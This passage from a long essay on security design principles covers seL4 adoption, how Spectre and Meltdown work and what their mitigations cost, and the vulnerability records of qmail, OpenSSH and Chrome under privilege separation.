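People therefore still have to read the theorem and its definitions. For xv6's file system, these come to about 4,000 lines, on top of a 21,000-line processor model that other people maintain. Together they are longer than the kernel. Economy of mechanism now applies to the specification as well, because only people can check it.

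### Who uses seL4

Gernot Heiser, a member of the original team, writes in *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) that security- and safety-critical systems now use the kernel and that its verification is "still unrivalled". The abstracts for the project's 2026 summit (seL4, 2026) describe specific projects. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has studied the kernel since 2016 and has spent the last few years building products with it. The company Kry10 sells an operating system based on it, and the Chinese carmaker NIO presented SkyOS, its software for vehicles. MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the US Air Force Research Laboratory have built satellite software on it. ABB, which makes control systems for energy and transport, was still evaluating it, and several other projects were prototypes.

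The abstracts give no figure for how many devices run seL4. One reports that QNX, a commercial microkernel without a comparable proof, is in more than 275 million cars. Together with the billions of phones that ran L4, this suggests that buyers accept small kernels that meet their needs but have rarely paid for the proof.

### Why mainstream systems stayed large

Linux and Windows support a very wide range of devices and programs, and moving the code that supports them out of the kernel would mean rewriting much of it. Speed was another reason to put code in the kernel. In 1996 Microsoft moved much of Windows NT's graphics code there to make it faster, and any flaw in that code could then endanger the whole system.

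The seL4 project puts its small kernel underneath the large one. According to the project's white paper, seL4 can run a complete Linux system as a guest, alongside other programs that Linux can reach only through channels the designer allows. The customer keeps the old software, but Linux is as large and flawed as before, so protection comes from keeping the important functions outside it.

Money matters at least as much. Kleppmann argues that for most software, the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of proving their absence. Those who would pay for a proof are often not the ones who bear the cost of a break-in. Cheaper proofs change this calculation, as do AI systems that now find flaws for both attackers and defenders.

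Regulation has not yet made up for this shortfall. At the 2026 summit, a panel planned to discuss a deadlock in which regulators won't require formal verification until the tools mature, and nobody will invest in the tools until there is a market. June Andronick, who heads the seL4 Foundation, has tried to break the deadlock by proposing three additions to the European standard for operating systems under the Cyber Resilience Act. The draft did not mention formal verification, so a manufacturer with a formally verified kernel would still have had to run weaker checks, such as scanning the source code for memory errors. The drafters accepted her additions but had not yet finished the text.

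## Speed measurements: Spectre, Meltdown and shared hardware

The seL4 kernel's proof assumed that the processor worked correctly. In January 2018 researchers published Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that read protected memory on ordinary processors even when the software contained no errors. Both work because programs belonging to different people share parts of the processor, the kind of sharing that the principle of least common mechanism is meant to limit.

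Operating-system developers responded with fixes that slow the machine. Engineers can turn most of them off one at a time and measure the difference, which Saltzer could not do in Multics.

### What programs share inside a processor

A processor can take hundreds of clock cycles to read from main memory. To avoid the wait, it keeps copies of recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories that many programs share. A program that times one of its own reads can tell whether the data was already in the cache.

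Processors also run later instructions while an earlier one is still waiting for data, which is called out-of-order execution. When the program reaches a branch whose outcome depends on a result that isn't ready, a predictor uses past behavior to guess which path the program will take. In speculative execution, the processor then runs the instructions on that path. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the results, but any data it loaded stays in the cache.

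Programs share the predictor too, so one program can influence what the processor does while running another. Many processors also run two programs on one core at the same time, a feature Intel calls hyper-threading, and those two programs share even more hardware.

### How the attacks work

In Meltdown, the attacker's program tries to read a byte of kernel memory, which it is not allowed to do. Vulnerable Intel chips block the read slightly too late, after the program's next instructions have used the byte to pick one of 256 places in the attacker's own array and the processor has loaded that place into the cache. The processor then discards the results of those instructions but leaves the cached copy. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 places, and if number 84 is the fastest, the secret byte is 84.

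*Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) describes a race between fetching the data and checking the permission. The processor checked every access, as complete mediation requires, but too late to prevent the leak.

Operating systems increased the damage from Meltdown by keeping the kernel's memory mapped into every program's address space, marked as off limits. They did this to make switching into and out of the kernel faster, as *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) explains. The kernel usually mapped all the memory in the machine, so an attacker who could read the kernel's part could read everyone's data. Lipp and colleagues read up to 503 KB a second with 0.02% of bytes wrong, and recovered passwords saved in Firefox. The attack worked on Intel chips going back to 2010, but they could not make it work on the AMD and Arm chips they tried.

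In Spectre, the attacker gets the victim's own code to fetch the secret. Suppose a kernel routine checks that a number is within the length of a list before looking up that entry. The attacker calls the routine many times with valid numbers, so the predictor comes to predict success, and then calls it with a number that is far too large. The processor runs ahead past the check, loads whatever lies at that distance from the start of the list, and leaves a trace in the cache, as in Meltdown. A second version, Spectre v2, makes the predictor predict the wrong destination for a jump, so that the processor briefly runs code of the attacker's choosing inside the victim.

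Spectre is harder to use than Meltdown because the attacker has to find suitable code in each program they target, but it affects processors from all the major makers. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) also describes a version written in JavaScript, which web pages can run, so a victim might only have to visit a website.

### Earlier warnings

Saltzer and Schroeder's page-fetching example and the Orange Book's rule on covert channels had already drawn attention to leaks through shared machinery. In 2005 Colin Percival showed that a program could steal an encryption key from another program running on the same Intel core by timing the cache they shared. Lipp and colleagues list later attacks that used cache timing to recover keys, to spy on what users typed and to find where the kernel sat in memory. To counter the last of these, researchers designed KAISER, which gave the kernel separate memory maps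 and also happened to stop Meltdown.

People had warned about shared caches for years, but not about instructions that the processor runs and then discards. Daniel Gruss, who helped discover Meltdown, writes in *Transient-Execution Attacks* that the field did not exist before 2018.

Chip makers had reasons to tolerate the leaks they knew about. They judged a processor by the results it gave programs, and discarded work didn't change those results. Trujillo and Yan, in *TONTOU*, recall that people had thought of wrong predictions mainly as a performance problem. The older attacks also required detailed knowledge of one target program, so chip makers could leave that program's developers to rewrite their code. Above all, the features that leaked made processors fast. Lipp and colleagues considered disabling out-of-order execution but rejected the idea because the effect on performance would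 be "devastating".

### What each fix costs

The fix for Meltdown removes nearly all kernel memory from a program's page table, the map the program uses to reach memory, and switches to a separate table whenever the program calls the kernel. A later group of attacks read leftover data from small buffers inside the processor, so the kernel now clears those buffers each time it returns to a program. To defend against Spectre v2, the kernel flushes the branch predictor when it switches between programs. It also restricts prediction in its own code, either with a processor setting or by replacing risky jumps with a longer instruction sequence that always directs speculation to harmless code.

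In *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (2022), Behrens timed these steps on eight processors. This table compares an Intel laptop chip from 2015 with an Intel server chip from 2021.

| Fix | When the cost falls | Cycles added, 2015 chip | Cycles added, 2021 chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate page tables | Each call to the kernel (two switches) | 382 | 0 |
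| Clearing buffers | Each return from the kernel | 518 | 0 |
| Flushing the predictor | Each switch between programs | 4,537 | 836 |
| Restricted prediction | Each indirect jump in the kernel | 19 | 1 |

The zeros are there because Intel changed the hardware, so the newer chip needs neither of the first two fixes, though it still needs to flush the predictor.

Web browsers run code from many sites, and the boundary between sites may lie inside a single program. Chrome's developers moved sites into separate processes, while Firefox relies partly on extra instructions that replace an out-of-range list position with zero. These instructions slow a standard JavaScript test by about 4%, and a similar guard on the types of objects slows it by about 6%.

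### Estimating the slowdown

Most of the cost falls at the boundary between a program and the kernel, so a rough estimate needs only two numbers:

share of time lost = boundary crossings per second × seconds added per crossing

On the 2015 chip, separate page tables and buffer clearing together add 900 cycles to each call, or about 0.35 microseconds at 2.6 billion cycles a second.

A program that mostly calculates might call the kernel 1,000 times a second. At 0.35 microseconds per call, it loses about 0.035% of its time, which adds roughly 12 seconds to a ten-hour job. A program that reads thousands of small files might make 200,000 calls a second and lose about 6.9%, which adds more than 40 minutes to a job of the same length. On the 2021 chip, these two fixes slow neither program.

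The formula leaves out some of the slowdown. Brendan Gregg, then an engineer at Netflix, found a performance loss of about 2% at 50,000 calls a second per processor from the page-table fix alone, according to The Register's *Meltdown's Linux patches alone add big load to CPUs* (2018). That is about 0.4 microseconds a call, more than twice the time for the two switches on Behrens's laptop chip, so the time per crossing measured on one machine may not apply to another.

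Switching page tables can also wipe the processor's record of where recently used memory is. The processor must then look up those locations again, and the time this takes depends on the program. In *KPTI/KAISER Meltdown Initial Performance Regressions*, Gregg (2018) predicted a performance loss of about 4% for a MySQL database and measured 5%. For a stress test with 210,000 system calls a second, he predicted less than 12% and measured 25%, all of which he attributed to these lookups.

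### Measured slowdowns

Behrens ran Linux with its default fixes on processors from 2014 to 2021, then switched the fixes off one by one. Results from identical runs differed by a couple of percent, about as much as some of the effects he wanted to measure, so he repeated each test until the uncertainty was small.

| Workload | Processors | Slowdown from the default fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite of kernel operations | Older Intel | Over 30% |
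| Same suite | Latest Intel | Under 3% |
| JavaScript in Firefox | Intel and AMD, old and new | 15–25% |
| Three programs that mostly calculate | Intel and AMD, old and new | Usually within 0.5% either way |
| Kernel test suite inside a virtual machine, fixes on the host | Intel and AMD, old and new | Within 3% either way |

The fall from 30% to 3% is good evidence that protection slows computers only a little once hardware makers design for it. JavaScript stayed slow because chip makers had not fixed the flaws that affect it.

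Performance losses in scientific computing were in between. *Effect of Meltdown and Spectre Patches on the Performance of HPC Applications* (Simakov, Innus and colleagues, 2018) compared real programs before and after the first patches. They lost 2–3% of their performance on one machine and 5–11% when spread over several. Some individual functions lost as much as 74%. *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* (Prout, Arcand and colleagues, 2018), from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, found the losses hard to avoid even on dedicated systems, where security matters less.

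The choice of software can matter as much as the choice of processor. MariaDB's *MyISAM and KPTI* reports that MyISAM, one method of storing database tables, can slow down badly with the page-table fix. With Aria, another storage method, the largest test took 6.34 seconds without the fix and 6.30 seconds with it. Aria keeps recently used data in its own cache, so it calls the kernel less often.

Tests that only call the kernel exaggerate the slowdown most people would notice. Acolyer (2019) reports in *An analysis of performance evolution of Linux's core operations* that the page-table fix slowed such tests by 22% on average and a file-reading test by 59%. Gregg expected Netflix's cloud systems to lose between 0.1% and 6% of their performance, and less than 2% after tuning. Datadog found in *The Meltdown/Spectre Saga* that average processor use rose by less than one percentage point on the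 computers it monitors for customers.

Behrens's low figures also leave out the protections that slow programs the most, because Linux does not turn them on by default. One flaw, Speculative Store Bypass, lets an attacker learn what a program has recently written to memory. Blocking it everywhere slowed one calculation program by up to 34%, so Linux blocks it only for programs that request it. On chips where the buffers leak, only turning off hyper-threading fully protects two programs that share a core, but Linux leaves hyper-threading on. A benchmark measures how much a given set of fixes slows a given machine, but not how many attacks those fixes stop or how many the missing ones would have stopped.

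### Switching protections off

Full separation would have slowed systems too much for most large operators. A complete defence against these attacks would require flushing several buffers very often and halting the neighbouring thread. *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2022) calls the resulting performance loss "unacceptable" in realistic use.

Some makers did give up hyper-threading, because their products often run code that the owner did not write. The OpenBSD project turned it off by default in June 2018, and Google did so in 2019 on vulnerable ChromeOS laptops. Amazon's guide to running Firecracker, its software for small virtual machines, recommends turning it off on computers that host strangers' programs.

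More often, developers have relaxed protections to gain speed. In January 2022 a new version of Linux stopped automatically blocking Speculative Store Bypass for a group of programs that included Firefox. In 2025 Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, agreed with Intel to drop Spectre protections from the software that runs general calculations on Intel graphics chips. The expected speed gain was up to 20%, and Intel already shipped its own copies without the protections, according to Wccftech's *Ubuntu To Disable Intel GPU Security Mitigations To Improve Graphics Performance*. The two companies reasoned that the kernel already had protections, which they left in place.

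Also in 2025, Linux developers made it easier for owners to choose which fixes to disable. Owners could already disable fixes one flaw at a time, but they had to know what each flaw was. They can now disable them by type of attack, such as a program attacking the kernel or one virtual machine attacking another, as the Linux kernel documentation's *Attack Vector Controls* explains. The guidance, posted in Patchew's *Documentation/x86*, suggests that owners who run only one virtual machine, or no untrusted ones, consider switching off the protection between virtual machines. This is better for psychological acceptability than the old list of flaws, because owners know who uses their machines but are unlikely to know what a branch predictor does.

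### Leaks found in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich showed that the predictor on Intel chips updates its record after a delay, which let an attacker bypass the hardware protection against Spectre v2. Intel issued an update, and its *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025) reports that the effect on standard benchmarks is within normal variation between runs. The ETH team, quoted in HotHardware's *Intel CPUs Face Renewed Data Leak Threat As Spectre Mitigations Fall Short*, measured a slowdown of up to 2.7%. Both can be right, since the ETH figure is a maximum.

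Researchers at the same university then found VMScape, an attack in which a customer's virtual machine reads memory from the computer that hosts it. It affects several generations of AMD and Intel chips. According to Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI*, the attack leaks 32 bytes a second, and the fix, an extra flush of the predictor, typically slows the system by about 1%.

In August 2026 Trujillo and Yan, of MIT, published an attack on the flushing. There is always a gap between flushing the predictor and using it. An ordinary program can set a timer so that an interrupt arrives in that gap, and the kernel's code for handling the interrupt changes the predictor's record again. This is like swapping a file in a print queue after the print service has checked it. On AMD's Zen 2 chips the gap is only a couple of instructions long, but the researchers landed interrupts in it often enough to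 read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes a second. In five of ten attempts they found the file that holds the administrator's scrambled password.

The chip makers responded differently to the report. AMD released a patch, and its *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) attributes the problem to Linux's implementation of the earlier fix. Intel paid the researchers a reward but thought no fix was required, and its *TONTOU* (2026) adds that the company had seen no complete real-world attack on its processors. The researchers had produced wrong predictions on Intel chips but a full leak only on AMD's. Arm told them it did not actively protect against this kind of leak. The researchers had also considered blocking interrupts during the gap, but MIT EECS's *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* reports that this would probably reduce speed too much.

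In the same month, SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reported that processors built on RISC-V, a newer, open alternative to the Intel and Arm designs, were vulnerable to every major kind of Spectre attack. In September the Dutch research group VUSec disclosed Branch Target Reuse, another version of Spectre v2. It targets compilers that translate code while a program is running, such as those in browsers and the Linux kernel. According to *New Spectre Attack Leaks Linux Root Password Hash in Minutes* (Underhill, 2026), it can extract the administrator's scrambled password in minutes.

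Some earlier fixes failed because they gave up too much security for speed. One AMD fix for Spectre v2 added no measurable delay on Zen 2, compared with 14 cycles for the standard method. Intel's researchers later found it inadequate, and AMD changed its advice, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Finds Bug in AMD's Spectre Mitigation, AMD Issues Fix*. *SpecIBT* (2026) lists bad trade-offs between security and efficiency among the common reasons Spectre defences fail.

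### Rare, or hard to see?

Schneier (2025), in *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections*, defended Ubuntu's choice, arguing that these attacks are hard to get working, that extracting useful data with them isn't easy, and that there are "way easier ways to attack systems". According to Claburn, a reporter for The Register, Intel said in 2025 that it knew of no real-world exploit of any flaw in this class. Copying a gigabyte at 5.47 bytes a second would take almost six years, compared with about 33 minutes for Meltdown at its fastest. Kaspersky's *Virtual-machine escape* adds that some published attacks on virtual machines assumed the attacker had already put malicious software on the host, which means the host was already compromised.

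The weak point in this argument is that a successful attack leaves very little evidence. The attacker's program reads its own memory and checks a clock, and ordinary system logs record neither. Compromise recording therefore doesn't help much, and finding no trace is weak evidence that no attack took place. Researchers have tried to detect the attacks through the processor's internal event counters, as in *Real time Detection of Spectre and Meltdown Attacks Using Machine Learning* (2020), but few owners watch for them. Working attack code also exists outside universities. In 2021 the researcher Julien Voisin found, on a public malware-scanning site, a program that used Spectre to read Linux's password file. It apparently came from a commercial kit for penetration testers.

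The lack of known attacks is fairly good evidence against widespread criminal use, because criminals would have to spread the code to many machines, and security companies would collect copies. It is much weaker evidence against use by a skilled attacker with one valuable target, who would need to run the code only once. It also comes from a period when most machines had the main protections on, so it can't show what would happen if owners switched them off.

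Trading protection for speed is easiest to defend on a computer where one person runs software they trust, which is roughly the case Canonical and Intel had in mind. Even there, a browser constantly runs code from strangers, so the trade is easier to justify for the graphics software than for the browser or the kernel. On a rented server, the provider gains the speed while its customers' data is at risk, and customers usually cannot check which protections the provider has left on.

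## Vulnerability records: qmail, OpenSSH and Chrome

Unlike Spectre and Meltdown, most break-ins depend on a bug in the software. Programs that handle data from strangers, such as mail servers and browsers, are the most exposed, and their developers can't expect to find every bug. Privilege separation limits what an attacker gains from the bugs that developers miss. The mail server qmail, the login server OpenSSH and the browser Chrome have all used it for at least 18 years, long enough to build up a public record of flaws.

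### qmail, a mail server in pieces

Daniel J. Bernstein, a mathematician at the University of Illinois at Chicago, began writing qmail in December 1995 because he was sick of the security holes in Sendmail, then the most popular mail server on the internet. All of Sendmail ran as root, the Unix administrator's account, which can do anything on the machine. A small bug anywhere in its 41,000 lines could give an attacker control of the whole computer. Fourteen Sendmail holes came to light in 1996 and 1997.

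Bernstein, in *The qmail security guarantee*, describes how he divided the same job among small programs that run under different accounts.

| Program | Account | Job | What an attacker gains by taking it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| qmail-smtpd | qmaild | Receives mail from the internet | Mail on its way in |
| qmail-send | qmails | Manages the queue | The queue |
| qmail-rspawn, qmail-remote | qmailr | Send mail to other sites | Mail on its way out |
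| qmail-local | The recipient | Delivers to one user | That user's files |
| qmail-start, qmail-lspawn | root | Start the other programs and local deliveries | The whole machine |

When a message arrives, qmail-smtpd passes it to qmail-queue, which only adds messages to the queue on disk. Then qmail-send works out where the message should go. If the recipient is local, qmail-lspawn starts qmail-local under that person's account, which is why qmail-lspawn needs root. The programs communicate through pipes and files and can't access one another's memory. An attacker who took over the programs in the first three rows of the table would control the queue but not the machine, because the remaining programs don't trust any data from those programs.

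The design also required less code. Sendmail had its own routines to check whether a user was allowed to read a mail-forwarding file, and they contained quite a few bugs. In qmail, the program that reads the file already runs as that user, so the operating system does the check. By Bernstein's count, the 1998 version of qmail had 124,540 words of code, against 232,188 for that year's Sendmail.

### The guarantee and the 64-bit flaw

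In March 1997 Bernstein offered $500 to the first person to publish a verifiable security hole in qmail. He excluded faults in the operating system and attacks that only make the server unavailable. In 2007, when more than a million mail servers ran qmail, he wrote that nobody had found a hole and doubled the offer.

Georgi Guninski, a security researcher, published three vulnerabilities in qmail in May 2005. They appeared only on 64-bit computers, where one program can use more than 4 GB of memory. Bernstein denied that they counted, arguing that nobody gives gigabytes of memory to each copy of qmail-smtpd.

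Fifteen years later the security company Qualys came across the same flaws during an audit. Qualys' *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020) explains that the packages it examined limited qmail-smtpd's memory, but none limited qmail-local's. An attacker could send a message with a header line almost 4 GB long. When qmail runs out of room for a line, it makes a new buffer one eighth larger. Here that would have been about 4.5 GB, but qmail kept the size in a 32-bit number, which can't go above 4 GB, so it wrapped round to about 0.5 GB. The program then copied nearly 4 GB into that buffer. Qualys used this to run commands as any user except root and a few system accounts.

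Bernstein replied that he ran every qmail service with a memory limit of about 12 MB and recommended the same to others. He paid no reward because he blamed the startup scripts, not qmail, as Qualys told Guninski. This is hard to accept for people who installed a standard package and had no limit on qmail-local. Relying on each packager to remember a setting violates the principle of fail-safe defaults.

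### Bernstein's case against least privilege

Bernstein (2007), in *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, concluded that least privilege was "fundamentally wrong" and that the parts of qmail built on it had contributed nothing to the program's security record.

Bernstein reasoned that because every security hole is a bug, programmers can make progress in three ways: write fewer bugs per line, write fewer lines, or reduce the number of lines they have to trust. He called code untrusted only if it cannot violate the user's security requirements however badly it behaves. Taking rights away from a program usually doesn't achieve this. Researchers had confined a helper program in the Netscape browser that looked up the addresses of websites, so that it could no longer read the disk. A bug in the helper still let an attacker give Netscape false addresses and steal the user's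 connections, so programmers had to fix the bug despite the confinement.

Bernstein applied the same reasoning to qmail. An attacker who captured qmail-remote could read and alter all outgoing mail, and Bernstein called this a disaster whether or not the attacker also got root. He credited qmail's record to its few bugs, which he attributed to keeping the program small and giving up programming habits that lead to mistakes.

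Bernstein's alternative was much tighter confinement. He showed how to run jpegtopnm, a program that converts a compressed picture into an uncompressed one, so that it could only read one picture, write one picture and use a limited amount of memory. A malicious file might take over the program completely, but the attacker could then only choose which picture came out, which he could have done by sending a different file.

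This is the best argument against least privilege, and it is partly right. Designers who follow the principle tend to list operating-system resources, such as files and network connections, but what the user cares about may be inside the program, and on a mail server it is mostly the mail.

Saltzer and Schroeder claimed only that least privilege limits the damage from a mistake. An attacker who gains root can read every file on the machine, alter the logs and leave a trapdoor behind, while one who takes over qmail-remote can do none of this without a further flaw. Bernstein wrote on his guarantee page that eleven of the twenty most recent Sendmail holes at the time worked only because Sendmail ran with root privileges even when an ordinary user started it.

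Bernstein's picture converter is also a very strict case of least privilege, since it has only the rights its job needs. The Netscape helper failed because one process handled answers about every website, so an attacker who took it over once could affect all of them. Bernstein's main contribution is the rule that a program should be divided so that each part handles data from a single source. This rule improves on the 1975 principle without refuting it.

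The 2020 flaw offers evidence for both sides. The attacker got users' accounts but not root, so the division Bernstein built into qmail held. But on a mail server, those accounts contain nearly everything worth stealing, as he had warned. His remedy, the memory limit, leaves the bug in place and takes away a resource the program doesn't need, which is the sort of measure he had dismissed in 2007.

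The remaining dispute is about how to spend limited time, and the answer depends on the size of the program. One careful person can get a program like qmail nearly free of bugs. Chrome's developers considered this out of reach for a browser, and Chromium Blog's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) described perfect code as "almost impossible to achieve".

It is also unclear how much of qmail's record is due to its design and how much to its author. The French network engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer complains in *Quelques pensées de Bernstein sur la sécurité* (2010) that Bernstein compares qmail only with Sendmail and never mentions Postfix, Exim or Courier. Postfix would be the most useful comparison, because it also divides its work among separate processes but has a different author.

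### OpenSSH: a monitor and a worker

A login server is harder to divide than a mail server, because it has to deal with a stranger on the network and also hold the rights to log that stranger in as anyone. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, explain how they did it in OpenSSH:

1. A listener, running as root, waits for connections and starts a monitor for each one, also as root.
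2. The monitor starts a worker, which switches to an otherwise unused account and can see only an empty directory. The worker does all the talking to the stranger.
3. When the worker needs something that requires root, it sends the monitor a request, for example to check a password or to sign a message with the server's secret key. The monitor returns the signature but never the key.
4. The monitor keeps track of how far the login has got. If it receives a request that isn't allowed at that stage, it shuts down.
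5. Once the user has logged in, the worker hands over the state of the connection and exits. The monitor starts a new worker under the user's own account.

An attacker who takes control of the worker before login has an account with no files. They can still connect to other services on the machine, use up processor time, or send the monitor malformed requests to look for a bug in it. After login, taking control of the worker gives them the rights of the user they logged in as, which they already had.

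The team looked at five earlier flaws in OpenSSH or its libraries that had let attackers become root. The flaws were in the code for checking packets, forwarding connections, compressing data, handling login tickets and running challenge-response logins. Attackers could exploit three of them without logging in. All five were in code that now runs in the worker, so none would have led straight to root. The team didn't know about some of these flaws when they divided the program, so they couldn't have designed the split around those.

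### What an even spread of flaws would predict

After the split, 17,589 lines of the server and its libraries ran without special rights and 8,391 ran with them. Provos and colleagues assumed that flaws are spread about evenly over the code and concluded that two thirds of new ones would no longer lead to root. Their estimate leaves out attackers who capture the worker and then find a way out of it. With that added, the calculation is:

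share of full compromises left = privileged share + unprivileged share × chance of escape

At one flaw per thousand lines, the server has about 26 flaws. Before the split, all 26 lead to root. Afterwards about 8 do, a fall of 68%. If an attacker in the worker can escape one time in four, perhaps through a flaw in the operating system, the share of full compromises that remains is 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.25, or 0.49, so the split prevents only about half of them.

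The estimate assumes that flaws are spread evenly through the code, which is doubtful. Flaws that attackers can use tend to collect in code that interprets complicated data from strangers, and designers move this code out of the privileged part first, so the estimate is probably too low. If flaws were spread evenly, the chance of all five earlier flaws falling in the unprivileged part would be only about one in seven. Five flaws are too few to prove much, but they also suggest an uneven spread. The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* quote security researcher Steven Bellovin's law that large programs are "even buggier than their size would indicate", so a small monitor should have fewer flaws per line than the large program it came from.

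But once only a third of the code leads to root, attackers who want root will search that third harder, and a record of flaws found before the split can't show this. The monitor also has the subtle work of tracking a login through its stages and, in OpenSSH, ending login attempts that take too long.

### regreSSHion

OpenSSH's worst flaw in recent years was in the code that ends slow logins. If a client doesn't log in within 120 seconds of connecting, a timer interrupts the server and runs a short routine to close the connection. That routine also writes a log entry, which on most Linux systems involves allocating memory. If the timer goes off while the server is rearranging its memory, the routine uses inconsistent records of that memory, and an attacker who has prepared its contents can run their own code.

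Qualys' *regreSSHion* (2024) describes an attack on OpenSSH that gives root access without a login. Privilege separation did not contain it because the flaw was in the privileged code. The attacker needed about 10,000 attempts to hit the right moment, and then had to guess a memory address with a 50% chance of being right. Against a server that accepts 100 connections every 120 seconds, the attack took six to eight hours on average. Qualys demonstrated it on 32-bit Linux and thought it would be much harder on the more common 64-bit systems.

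The name regreSSHion comes from "regression". Mark Dowd reported the flaw in 2006 and the developers fixed it, but a change to the logging code in October 2020 accidentally removed the fix. Qualys still called the flaw "one slip-up in an otherwise near-flawless implementation".

The OpenSSH developers were already dividing the server further when the flaw became public. About six weeks earlier, Damien Miller had announced in *Splitting sshd* (2024) that he wanted all the privileged code to end up in a separate program from the unprivileged code. Until then, the monitor and the worker had been two copies of one program. A copy starts with everything in its parent's memory, including code it will never need, whereas a separate program loads only its own code.

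The version that fixed regreSSHion in July 2024 split off the listener, which no longer needs code for the login protocol. OpenSSH (2024) also removed the last way to turn privilege separation off, and the server now blocks addresses that keep connecting without logging in, which makes an attack that needs 10,000 attempts much harder. Version 10.0 moved the code that handles clients before they log in to a separate program. That left two steps from the list in Miller's *Splitting of sshd binaries in 9.8* (2024): a separate program for the worker that runs after login, and another to help the monitor check logins.

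Some of this work undoes shortcuts in the 2003 design, which passed the compression state from worker to monitor through memory that both could reach. Developers later found that some compilers removed a length check from the code managing that memory, which might have let a compromised worker attack the monitor. They removed pre-login compression, according to older release notes distributed by the Unix company Xinuos. Sharing memory between a more privileged and a less privileged process goes against the principle of least common mechanism.

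In July 2026 the developers also gave up some compatibility. On Linux the worker also runs in a sandbox that limits the requests it can make to the kernel. If the sandbox failed to start, the server used to log the error and continue, so that it would work on systems without the feature. According to OpenSSH (2026), the server now stops, and people who build it for such systems have to leave the sandbox out deliberately.

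### Chrome: the renderer and the browser process

Chrome was already split into two parts when Google released it in September 2008, as Barth, Jackson and Reis explain in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*. The browser process has the user's rights and opens files, uses the network and draws the window. The renderer interprets web pages and runs their programs in a sandbox that blocks its access to files and devices. When a page needs an image, the renderer requests it from the browser process. When the page is ready, the renderer sends back a picture of it to display. If a site requests a file upload, the browser process shows the list of files, and the renderer gets only the one the user picks.

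In 2008, an attacker who took over a Chrome renderer could not install software or read the user's documents. But one renderer could hold pages from several sites, so the attacker could read the cookies that kept the user logged in to other sites. Bernstein had made this complaint about browsers in 2007.

Barth and colleagues examined flaws disclosed in other browsers and found that about 70% of the most serious ones, those that let an attacker run arbitrary code, were in the rendering engine. This is better evidence than a count of lines of code, because it doesn't assume that flaws are spread evenly through the code. If none of those attackers could escape the sandbox, it would cut full compromises by about 70%. They added that the number of flaws is not an ideal measure of security.

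Chrome closed the gap between sites ten years later with Site Isolation, which limits each renderer to pages from a single site and has the browser process hold back certain data that belongs to other sites. Google turned it on for all sites in desktop Chrome in 2018, largely because of Spectre. Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov argued in *Site Isolation* (2019) that putting several sites in one renderer was no longer enough. In October 2019 Google extended the protection on desktops to cover renderers that an attacker controls completely (Chromium Blog, *Recent Site Isolation improvements*, 2019).

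Site Isolation uses more memory because it runs more processes. Early tests showed Chrome using about 20% more, according to gHacks' *Firefox's Project Fission*, and Google put the increase at 10–13% in real use when it turned the feature on. Phones have less memory, so in 2019 Chrome for Android isolated only sites where users type passwords.

Attackers sometimes escape the sandbox. Google fixed eight Chrome flaws in 2025 that attackers were already using. Four were in the JavaScript engine, which runs inside the renderer, so an attacker needed at least one more flaw to reach the user's files. In March, Kaspersky found spies using a flaw that let them escape the sandbox to attack Russian media organisations and universities. Windows programs refer to open resources by numbers called handles, and one special number means "the thread now running". A captured renderer sent that number to the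 browser process, which interpreted it as its own thread and sent back a real handle to that thread. The Multics routine that Karger and Schell exploited had a similar flaw, because it used its own rights on something that a less trusted program had supplied.

In February 2026 Google patched another flaw that attackers were using, this time in the code for style sheets. It let them run code only inside the sandbox.

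### What the counts leave out

Public vulnerability records don't include the break-ins that a sandbox prevented. If an attacker takes over a renderer, finds nothing worth having and leaves, nobody may ever know. The count also depends on who decides what qualifies as a flaw. Anyone who accepted Bernstein's rulings would have counted no flaws in qmail for fifteen years, while three published ones remained in the code. The reintroduced OpenSSH flaw went unreported for almost four years, even though OpenSSH is one of the most closely studied programs in the world.

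Vulnerability totals also rise when people search harder. In August 2026 OpenSSH (2026) said it had received a large number of security reports from AI models or people using them. Many turned out not to matter, but in several cases a second researcher independently found a bug that an AI tool had already reported. The developers concluded that attackers could probably find the same bugs, and began releasing fixes more often. A jump in OpenSSH's count for 2026 would therefore mostly reflect the extra searching, since the code had changed much less than the tools used to search it.

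The overlap between two teams' findings can be more useful than a total count, because it allows an estimate of how many bugs nobody has reported. If one team finds 20 bugs, another finds 15, and 10 are the same, the second team has found half of the first team's bugs. If it also found half of all the bugs, there are about 30, including about 5 that neither team found. The estimate is probably low, because teams with similar tools miss the same bugs. The OpenSSH project gave no figures that would allow this calculation.

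### Why these three teams could afford it

In all three programs, the work that needs high privileges is small and happens rarely. OpenSSH's worker contacts the monitor a few times during a login and hardly at all afterwards, so dividing the program added about 0.002 seconds to a 0.775-second compressed login, less than the variation between runs. To divide it, Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of the 44,000 lines and added 3,000. qmail starts an extra process for each delivery, but the delay is negligible for mail. Bernstein had complained that most programmers would reject such designs as too slow without trying them, and these measurements support his complaint.

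Their users also didn't have to learn anything new. Websites worked as before in Chrome's sandbox, and Miller expected users to notice almost nothing about the 2024 split of OpenSSH except a new name in the list of running programs.

Other developers were slow to follow. Douglas Kilpatrick, who offered programmers a library for dividing their own software, wrote in *Privman* (2003) that the existing ways of making Unix programs safer were not gaining acceptance. Bernstein and Google had the advantage of writing new programs, so they could put the boundaries where they wanted them. Mozilla had to fit site isolation into Firefox, a much older browser, and the work involved nearly every Firefox engineering team. Mozilla aimed to finish the groundwork in February 2019, and most desktop users got the feature only at the end of 2021, more than three years after Chrome users.

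## Field use: SELinux, default settings and what people switch off

The developers of qmail, OpenSSH and Chrome divided their own programs into parts, but an administrator who installs somebody else's program usually can't do that. Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux) limits a program from the outside by adding mandatory access control to the Linux kernel.

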